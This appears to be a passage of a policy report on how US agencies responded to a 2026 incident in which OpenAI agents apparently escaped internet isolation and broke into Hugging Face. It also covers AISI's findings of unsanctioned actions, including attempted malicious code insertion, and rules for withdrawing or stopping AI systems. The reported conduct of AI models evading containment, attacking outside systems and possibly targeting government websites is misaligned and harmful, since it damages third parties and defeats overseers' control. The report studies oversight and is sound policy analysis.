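During internal tests in July 2026, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its technical report. OpenAI and two independent research firms published separate reports on the incident on 26 August, according to Forlini (2026).

The table compares what the public learned with what American agencies did. Most of the dates for the agencies come from Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026) and *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

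| Date in 2026 | What became known | What agencies did |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July | | Federal customers of ChatGPT Enterprise got access to the new GPT-5.6 models |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | |
| By 23 July | OpenAI's models were responsible | The White House was monitoring the incident |
| Late July | | The Department of Health and Human Services got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved |
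| 4 August | Outside testers had also seen OpenAI models exceed their limits | |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two research firms published their findings | |
| 31 August | | The Pentagon launched ChatGPT Mil on GenAI.mil |
| 25 September | OpenAI's models may have gone after government websites | |

None of these reports mentions an American defence, intelligence or civilian agency that paused or limited its use of OpenAI's models after the break-in. An agency could have done so quietly, especially on a classified network. Suppose an observer thought there was a 50 percent chance that at least one agency had paused its use, and a 40 percent chance that the public would have heard of any such pause. Hearing nothing should lower the first estimate only to 37.5 percent.

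The health department disabled Claude on the president's order, without evidence that the model was dangerous. For Sol, it had no order, but a news report about a laboratory test had given it evidence of danger. Agencies seem to have responded much more readily to the order than to the evidence, though they have far less choice about following a president's order than about acting on a news report.

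The way models reached civilian agencies also made carrying on easier than stopping. OpenAI supplied GPT-5.6 under its existing authorisation from FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use. An agency that already paid for ChatGPT Enterprise could therefore get Sol without approving a new product, and someone would have had to act to keep it out. Omission bias and attachment to the status quo can favour a new model when an agency receives the developer's new releases by default.

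FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, responded to the incident on 23 July by telling companies that were careless about security, "I don't want you in the federal marketplace". His office could have restricted OpenAI, but Sol was available to health department staff by the end of the month.

The Pentagon's launch of ChatGPT Mil was a more deliberate decision, with a date and a press release. OpenAI had announced the plan on 9 February, long before the break-in, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). In June an OpenAI official expected the launch in early July, but it came about eight weeks later. The incident cannot have caused the whole delay, because the expected date had already passed when Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. It may have prolonged the security testing, though a former defence official described the usual testing as "arduous".

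By 31 August the Pentagon also had more reason to take the incident seriously than it had in July. A review by the evaluator METR had just found that about 700 agents took part, whereas earlier accounts suggested one or two, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI admitted that early signals could have triggered a faster response. The Pentagon launched ChatGPT Mil five days later. Anyone who wanted time to read the reports and question OpenAI could have asked for another month with little disruption, because GenAI.mil already offered Gemini.

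A defence official said that, unlike the public version, ChatGPT Mil was built in a separate environment because sensitive information cannot go into a commercial one. The former defence official added that the NSA looks for ways that attackers might get in or the model might get out. This check addresses the kind of failure that OpenAI had suffered, so the Pentagon may have had good grounds to go ahead. But a separate environment doesn't change what a model has learned to do. If ChatGPT Mil runs a close relative of Sol, the NSA's check makes an escape less likely but offers little protection against a misleading summary.

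The Pentagon had also limited the tool's uses. Officials said they did not want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat, and the press release mentioned planning, policy, logistics and administration. But NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok* notes that the announcement left open whether "planning" includes military operations. OpenAI had a separate agreement that restricted some military uses of its models, but it was unclear from the announcement whether those restrictions covered ChatGPT Mil.

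*OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the 25 September disclosure that government may have been a victim. An agency that had dismissed the break-in as a quarrel between two companies would find that view harder to defend afterwards.

### Organisations that did stop

Britain's AISI acted within an hour when agents misbehaved in its own tests. On 28 July its security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). Staff found that an agent had tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. They ended the tests, isolated the machines and disabled internal access to the institute's most capable models.

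AISI later found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of its 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. This suggests that Mythos 5 misbehaved more in this test, although many of the actions were part of one episode. The NSA had reportedly begun deploying an earlier version of Mythos in April. The NSA's response to AISI's findings would test the argument much better than the Pentagon's launch of a chatbot for paperwork, because the NSA had chosen Mythos for work it considered important.

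AISI, a government body, dropped these models on safety grounds, but it was testing them rather than relying on them. Its staff had also seen the behaviour in their own logs, so they didn't have to judge whether another laboratory's result applied to them. Stopping had almost no chance of causing a mission failure, and any later harm would have been easy to trace to whoever let the agents continue, so both the public interest and fear of blame favoured stopping.

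The GSA, which was closer to an ordinary user, kept Grok off USAi, a platform where federal staff try out different models. It did so largely because of safety concerns, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026), and kept Grok off even after officials were told to put xAI's logo on the site. This was a refusal to adopt a model, so nobody lost a tool. Particle.news reports that several agencies reduced their daily use of Grok, which counts as a restriction. Their reason may have been quality, since Futurism notes that Grok did notably worse on benchmarks than other leading models.

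OpenAI had more at stake than either of these bodies because its income depends on new models. It still paused some work on its models and delayed the release of its next one, Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). This fits the earlier prediction that fear of blame favours caution once a scandal has broken, although OpenAI may also have wanted to fix the problem.

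The Trump administration was willing to restrict American models too, when their main users were outside government. In June it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, the first such request before a release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Earlier that month the Commerce Department had in effect banned Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model for two weeks, AP (2026) reported. Both measures were about what people might do with the models. They took away little of the government's own capability, but defenders outside government did feel the loss. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes a warning that blunt restrictions can "slow patching" and push people towards less transparent workarounds.

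Police forces and armed services in other countries may also have dropped unreliable models without publicity, for example by letting a trial contract lapse.

### Why agencies might have carried on

The simplest explanation is that officials thought the incidents did not apply to the models they used. OpenAI encouraged this view when it said, in a statement about incidents at two outside testers, that some cyber tests lower a model's safeguards and do not show "how models ordinarily behave" (OpenAI, 2026). AISI, which had no product to sell, also cautioned that its test conditions differed from public use, and said it had no clear sign of such behaviour elsewhere. But it also found that faulty instructions did not fully explain the agents' behaviour.

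An official could accept all this and still learn something from the break-in. Suppose such an incident during testing is twice as likely if the deployed model is dangerous as if it is safe. An official who began with a 1 percent estimate of danger should then raise it to about 2 percent. That is below the 2.5 percent threshold in the earlier example, so continuing to use the model would be right. But it is above the 0.5 percent threshold for an agency with a tested fallback, so that agency should at least have considered stopping. If the incident were three times as likely, the estimate would rise to 2.9 percent, and even the agency without a fallback should withdraw the model. Reasonable officials could disagree about whether the ratio is 2 or 3, so we can infer little about their motives from their decision to continue.

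Assurances from developers seem to have mattered in both cases. The White House called xAI about Grok, and after the break-in it worked with companies on safety measures that they kept secret. The companies proposed ideas to keep their federal contracts, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). An official who knew that the White House was handling the matter might have seen no need for a separate decision. That official would have been deferring to superiors as much as trusting OpenAI.

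Mission need explains less, because ChatGPT Mil was a new tool for routine work and users already had Gemini. Agencies may have depended more on OpenAI's models on classified networks, where those models were replacing Claude during the break-in and its aftermath. Pausing them in August would have left some units with neither their old model nor its replacement. A safety pause might therefore have been hardest while the Pentagon was withdrawing Claude for political reasons.

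Political preference is a plausible explanation in a broad sense. The Pentagon's leaders had made fast adoption a goal, and an official boasted to Vincent of "moving at wartime speed". CyberScoop (2026) reports that five Democratic senators, in their letter about the break-in, complained that the administration had been too passive about OpenAI while overreaching against Anthropic. This difference in treatment might reflect a preference for one company over the other. But the administration had also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June, so favouritism does not fully explain it.

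Unequal blame explains the civilian agencies' behavior better than the Pentagon's. At the health department, Sol could arrive without anyone signing a new order, while blocking it would have been a visible decision that disappointed users. At the Pentagon, the launch was the visible decision, so an official worried about being blamed for a later harm should have wanted a delay, particularly so soon after the reports of 26 August. Either officials there did not expect much blame, or they feared being blamed for slowness more than for a harm. The Pentagon's monthly reports on deployment make the second possibility believable, but no official has said so.

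Congress may also have reduced the blame that officials expected for continuing to use the models. The leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, Ogles and Ramirez (2026), wrote to OpenAI on 31 July. The Office of Representative Casar (2026) published another letter to the company, and in September Senator Josh Hawley wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman, as part of a Senate investigation, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). All of them questioned OpenAI, which had lost control of its models, rather than the agencies that kept using them. Warren and the six senators, by contrast, had addressed their letters about Grok to the Pentagon. Hegseth went ahead anyway, so a written warning may do little when its senders belong to the minority party and can't make much trouble for the recipient.

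Many officials may also never have considered the question. A senior Pentagon official almost certainly knew about the break-in, but the person who manages software licences at a civilian department might have known only that a new version had appeared. In that case, nobody in that office would have been trying to avoid blame or weighing the mission.

### Documents and testimony that would tell these explanations apart

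Since the explanations predict the same outcome, investigators would need to see what officials knew and wrote before they acted.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Unequal blame | An official thought the model too risky but kept it for fear of what would follow a failed mission |
| Mission need | A list, made before the decision, of operations that would suffer without the model |
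| The incident did not apply | A technical comparison between the agency's version and the one that misbehaved |
| Developer's assurance | Letters or calls from the developer, followed by approval without an independent test |
| Political preference | An instruction to proceed, or gentler treatment of one company than of another with the same fault |
| Inattention | No message or meeting about the incident before the decision |

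The dates on these documents would matter a great deal. Michael's memo on the risks of Claude, for example, is poor evidence of why his superiors acted, because he finished it after they announced their decision. A comparison between ChatGPT Mil and Sol dated 20 August would support the view that officials had judged the incident irrelevant, while one dated 20 September would suggest that they had needed an answer for Congress.

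Some useful documents probably exist already. Contracts obtained by The Intercept required AI companies to give the Pentagon "risk forecasting" about their own products. If OpenAI or xAI delivered such forecasts, an inspector general could use them to check whether the department had been warned before the incidents and who had read the warning. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, doubts that the companies are good at such predictions, but even a poor forecast would help establish what officials had been told.

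The dates of the NSA's tests of ChatGPT Mil would be even more informative. If the agency repeated its tests for escape after 21 July, when the break-in was becoming public, somebody took the incident seriously and was satisfied with the result. If it relied on tests from the spring, the department may have gone ahead because the launch was already scheduled.

Officials seldom put fear of blame in writing, so the best witness to it would be someone who had proposed a pause and then dropped the idea. Investigators could ask what this official's colleagues had objected to, and whether a tested replacement or a superior's signature would have changed the decision. A public hearing would be a bad place to ask, since the official could simply answer that the incident did not apply. The German managers admitted to defensive decisions in an anonymous survey, and American officials might also be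 franker if nobody could connect the answers to them.

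## Rules that decide who must prove what

An agency usually keeps a model until somebody orders it to stop, so the burden of proof falls on whoever doubts the model. A rule can shift that burden to the people who want the model by ending its use on a set date unless an official signs to keep it. American civilian agencies have worked under such a rule since 2024.

### The civilian rule and its waiver

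The rule dates from a 2024 memo by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to apply minimum practices to AI affecting people's rights or safety, or stop using it. The Trump administration replaced the memo with OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), but kept the rule for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. The practices include testing before deployment, an impact assessment with an independent review, and continued monitoring. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt them or "safely discontinue" the use.

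However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice. Under the test OMB set, the officer must determine in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or that it "would create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must assess the particular system in its context, can't delegate the decision, and must recertify the waiver every year. The second ground amounts to mission need, and the officer judges how much of an impediment is acceptable.

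Reversing the default also changes who can expect blame. An agency follows OMB's rule when it lets a use lapse, but needs a signature to keep the use going without the required practices. If this changed how easily blame can be traced as much as the order to remove Claude and the Pentagon's exemption memo did in the earlier example, the blame-averse official's threshold would again fall from 100 to about 6 percent.

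The rule calls for a second signature, from the person who accepts the risk of using the AI. That person must first see the independent reviewer's comments, so they can't easily claim ignorance later. But OMB encourages agencies to choose someone "accountable for the mission outcome", who has the most to lose if a mission fails without the tool.

These rules do not apply to the models that security agencies depend on most. The memos exclude national security systems, which include those used for intelligence, weapons and the command of forces, and they exempt the intelligence agencies from the minimum practices. The practices would also need additions to suit a suspect frontier model, since none requires a test for misaligned aims.

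### What agencies did at the deadlines

In the first round, most agencies seem to have asked for more time. ICTworks' *Critical Analysis of 2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) counts 206 uses that received extensions of up to a year, which it says were 91 percent of the uses the rule covered. The totals in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* imply a share nearer 60 percent, perhaps because some agencies reported uses late. OMB had said it would not renew the extensions, but its 2025 memo gave every agency a new deadline, four months after the last extension would have expired.

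Agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) counts 445 of them as high-impact. Agencies exempted another 110 uses in categories OMB presumes to be high-impact, roughly one for every four they accepted as high-impact. When the risk management deadline passed, a reporter asked 28 agencies what they had done. The table gives some of the results from FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

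| Agency | What it did by the April 2026 deadline or soon after |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Reported on the practices for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired or rolled back four others |
| Labor | Paused or ended uses that did not comply, without saying how many |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot |
| NASA | Removed uses that did not comply, but had not finished an independent review of its one high-impact use |
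| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use and had not finished the practices for another |
| Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services | Published no update |

FedScoop describes only one waiver in use. It excuses a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, and the Energy Department does not class the tool as high-impact, so the waiver may have been unnecessary. About 9 percent of the uses in the government-wide inventory, or some 320, were retired. Agencies count a use as retired whatever their reason for ending it, so the figure is weak evidence about safety.

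The practices may have got in the way more often than the small number of waivers suggests. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires an agency to report each waiver within 30 days and publish a summary with its justification, so an official who fears blame would rather reclassify a use or miss the deadline than seek a waiver. The FBI, for example, had nine high-impact uses, including facial recognition, and had not completed the required impact assessments ahead of the deadline, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*.

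Some of the reclassifications were probably correct. The Energy Department's two reclassified systems were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, an office assistant that may never be the main basis for a decision. But Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that the "principal basis" test was "extremely narrow". The test would be even narrower in intelligence work, where an analyst who reads a model's summary and then writes an assessment can always say the assessment was their own. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, thinks it is easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all. Her question would make a better rule for security agencies than the "principal basis" test.

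### Limits set before deployment

An agency can also decide in advance which test results it would refuse to accept. Pistillo and Stix recommend writing acceptable failure rates into each system's test plan. The plan would set how often a model may deceive its testers or evade oversight, over how many tests and in what circumstances. An agency might accept a model that schemes only after strong prompting but would reject one that schemes unprompted. They also suggest giving a developer a production contract only if its prototype stays within the limits.

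Such a limit lowers both the traceability of a failure after withdrawal (t_w) and the blame for it (B_w), because the official who withdraws the model is following a plan that superiors approved. The agency also sets the limit before any operation depends on the model, when a strict limit would not take a tool away from anyone.

Suppose an agency runs 1,000 tests, in which a safe model misbehaves once on average and a dangerous one four times. If the agency put the chance that the model is dangerous at 1 percent before testing, two incidents would lower it to 0.8 percent and three would raise it to 3.1 percent. The public's threshold is 2.5 percent, so the agency should withdraw the model at the third incident. A blame-averse official with the results in writing, whose threshold is 25 percent, would wait for the fifth. The table shows the average loss to the public under different limits,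 using the same harms and probabilities as earlier.

| Agency withdraws the model at | Safe models withdrawn | Dangerous models withdrawn | Average loss per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First incident | 63% | 98% | 0.032 |
| Second incident | 26% | 91% | 0.015 |
| Third incident | 8% | 76% | 0.009 |
| Fifth incident | 0.4% | 37% | 0.013 |
| Never | 0% | 0% | 0.020 |

A limit can therefore be too strict. Pistillo and Stix note that the acceptable rate could be zero for uses such as warfighting, but in this example zero tolerance causes a greater loss than never withdrawing any model, because it removes so many safe ones. A tested fallback cuts the loss from zero tolerance to about 0.007 and makes withdrawal at the second incident the best choice. So an agency should arrange its fallback before it chooses a strict limit.

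Nobody knows these rates for real models. Pistillo and Stix would use the rates to identify clearly intolerable results, but they concede that evaluators are not close to finding a precise threshold for scheming.

Leaders can also waive a limit once it becomes inconvenient. OMB's deadline moved by 16 months in peacetime, and a war would create far more pressure. Banning waivers might only encourage agencies to set limits that no model could exceed. A better rule would probably make each waiver expire after a few weeks and require a signature from someone outside the unit that uses the model.

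### Safety cases and fallbacks

Even with failure rates, the agency still has to find the fault. With a safety case, the developer has to argue from evidence that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm in a particular setting. Pistillo and Stix mention safety cases only as a possible future requirement, because the method is still new. They would want the case to show that the model is unlikely to be misaligned (p in the threshold formula) and unlikely to do harm if it is (h). If the agency could not use a model without an acceptable case, an official would no longer have to prove that the model was dangerous.

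A safety case is worth more than a developer's reassurance only if it is harder to write for a dangerous model than for a safe one. Suppose independent reviewers accept 90 percent of the cases for safe models and 30 percent for dangerous ones. If an official put the probability that a model is dangerous at 5.7 percent after a failed test, an accepted case would lower it to about 2 percent, just under the public's threshold. A rejected case would raise it to about 30 percent, high enough that even the blame-averse official with a written warning would withdraw the model.

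These figures assume good reviewers, and few people have both the technical skill and the clearances to review a secret system. Honest reviewers might also have to reject every case today, since no frontier model has been verified. The agency would then be tempted to lower the standard for all uses. It could instead accept cases for limited uses, such as work on unclassified documents, where a misaligned model has fewer chances to do harm.

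A tested fallback lowers q, the chance that withdrawal causes a mission to fail. OMB requires agencies to have a plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that performs badly, but an agency may never have tried its plan. It could turn its model off for one working day a month and record which tasks stopped. The agency would lose about 5 percent of the model's working time, and officials would have a measured value of q to weigh against their users' complaints.

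Agencies have no fallback for some of the work that AI models do. If a model searches more intercepted messages than analysts could ever read, turning it off leaves most of them unsearched. In such cases, the threshold for withdrawing the model should be higher, in the public interest.

### Authority to stop a system

An official who is convinced that a model is dangerous may still lack the power to stop it. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) argues that besides an off switch, there must be laws that settle who may use it, what evidence justifies using it, and whose knowledge counts. Perez examined forty legal and policy instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully specified how to coordinate a stop or when the system could resume.

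Perez also had two language models classify reports of harm from AI, and found that no one stopped the system in about 80 percent of 1,213 incidents. The missing element was mostly technical in cases where someone could have stopped an AI agent but did not, and mostly legal or institutional for economic and informational harms. The 80 percent figure probably overstates how rarely people stop dangerous systems, since a system stopped early may never cause a reportable incident.

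People with the authority to stop something do not always use it. Perez describes a man whose clothing caught in a Massachusetts escalator in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the stop button, though any of them could have. He died ten days later. An agency that told all its analysts they could suspend a model might likewise find that none of them did, so it should make suspension one named person's job.

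A stop officer with no responsibility for missions would be blamed differently. Suppose all outcomes are equally traceable, but critics blame the officer a quarter as much as an ordinary official for a failed mission and four times as much for a harm the officer should have prevented. The officer's threshold would be about 1.6 percent, below the public's 2.5 percent, so the officer would stop models too readily.

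The agency could limit the damage by letting the officer suspend a model for three days, after which the agency's head would have to confirm or end the suspension. A short suspension leaves less time for a mission to fail. Clear conditions for restarting the model would also help. When the US government restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, access returned in stages after Anthropic had trained a filter to block the bypass that had caused concern.

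### Shared and independent decisions

Under the formula, sharing the decision among a committee may not change the threshold for someone who cares only about blame. If five people share the decision, each may take a fifth of the blame for a failed mission and a fifth of the blame for a harm, so the two reductions cancel out.

A committee does help officials who also care about the public. In the earlier example, an official who gave blame a weight of 10 had a threshold of about 19 percent. If sharing the blame cuts that weight to 2, the threshold falls to about 6 percent. This works only if each member still feels fully responsible for the outcome. If each member's concern for the public also falls to a fifth, the threshold returns to 19 percent, and the committee's only effect is to make its members harder to hold responsible.

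OMB requires large civilian agencies to have an AI governance board, chaired at about deputy secretary level, but leaves decisions on waivers to one officer. A security agency could similarly take advice from several people and disclose, at least to its overseers, what each had recommended before the group met.

The voting rule also decides who has to prove what. Suppose three reviewers work independently, and each would object to 60 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones. If one objection is enough to remove a model, the panel removes 94 percent of dangerous models but also 27 percent of safe ones. If removal takes a majority, it removes 65 percent of dangerous models and 3 percent of safe ones. Using the earlier values, the majority rule harms the public less when there is no fallback, and the single-objection rule harms it less when there is one. But reviewers who all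 read the same test report would not be independent, and their agreement would be much weaker evidence.

### Judging officials by their procedure

Because of outcome bias, an official can be blamed for a sensible decision that turns out badly. An agency could promise to judge officials by how they decided: whether they read the test results, consulted the users and recorded their reasons. If superiors kept the promise, B_w would be lower for anyone who withdrew a model in good faith before a mission failed.

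Many psychologists have favoured this kind of process accountability over judging people by results. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) tested it in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community's research agency. For ten months, 1,850 people estimated the probabilities of events such as a North Korean missile test. The researchers randomly assigned them to be held accountable for their accuracy, for the quality of their reasoning, or for both equally. The table shows the error of each group's average forecast as a Brier score, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. The last column shows the probability a forecaster would have to give the right answer on every two-option question to get the same score.

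| What forecasters answered for | Brier score | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 63% |
| Both | 0.297 | 61% |
| Process | 0.330 | 59% |

The group held accountable for outcomes was the most accurate, and its lead grew over the season. In a separate comparison, people held accountable for outcomes scored 0.282 and people not held accountable for anything scored 0.411, though Chang and colleagues had not assigned the unaccountable group at random. The process group had one clear advantage, which was that other forecasters changed their estimates after reading 10.6 percent of its explanations, compared with 8.2 percent of the outcome group's.

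This counts against judging everyone by procedure, but it does not settle how to judge an official who withdraws a model. The forecasters learned from up to 137 questions with clear answers. An official may make one such decision in a career and never find out whether the model was dangerous, and so would have little chance to learn from outcomes. The experiment also measured the accuracy of forecasters whose careers were not at risk, while the remedy is supposed to make people more willing to act on what they already believe.

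An agency could score its testers on accuracy, since they make many predictions about how models will behave, and judge the official who acts on their estimates by procedure. The process group gave persuasive explanations, which suggests that an official who expects to defend a decision may also write a warning that superiors find easier to act on.

Procedure can also protect an official from blame for keeping a dangerous model. If careful paperwork halves the blame for either mistake, a blame-averse official's threshold for withdrawing the model does not change. Chang and colleagues also warn that pure process accountability may give people too little reason to look beyond the rules. To lower the threshold, the agency would have to give officials more protection for withdrawing a model than for keeping one. It could excuse an official who followed the procedure and withdrew a model by mistake,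 but not one who, without a waiver, kept a model that had exceeded its limit.
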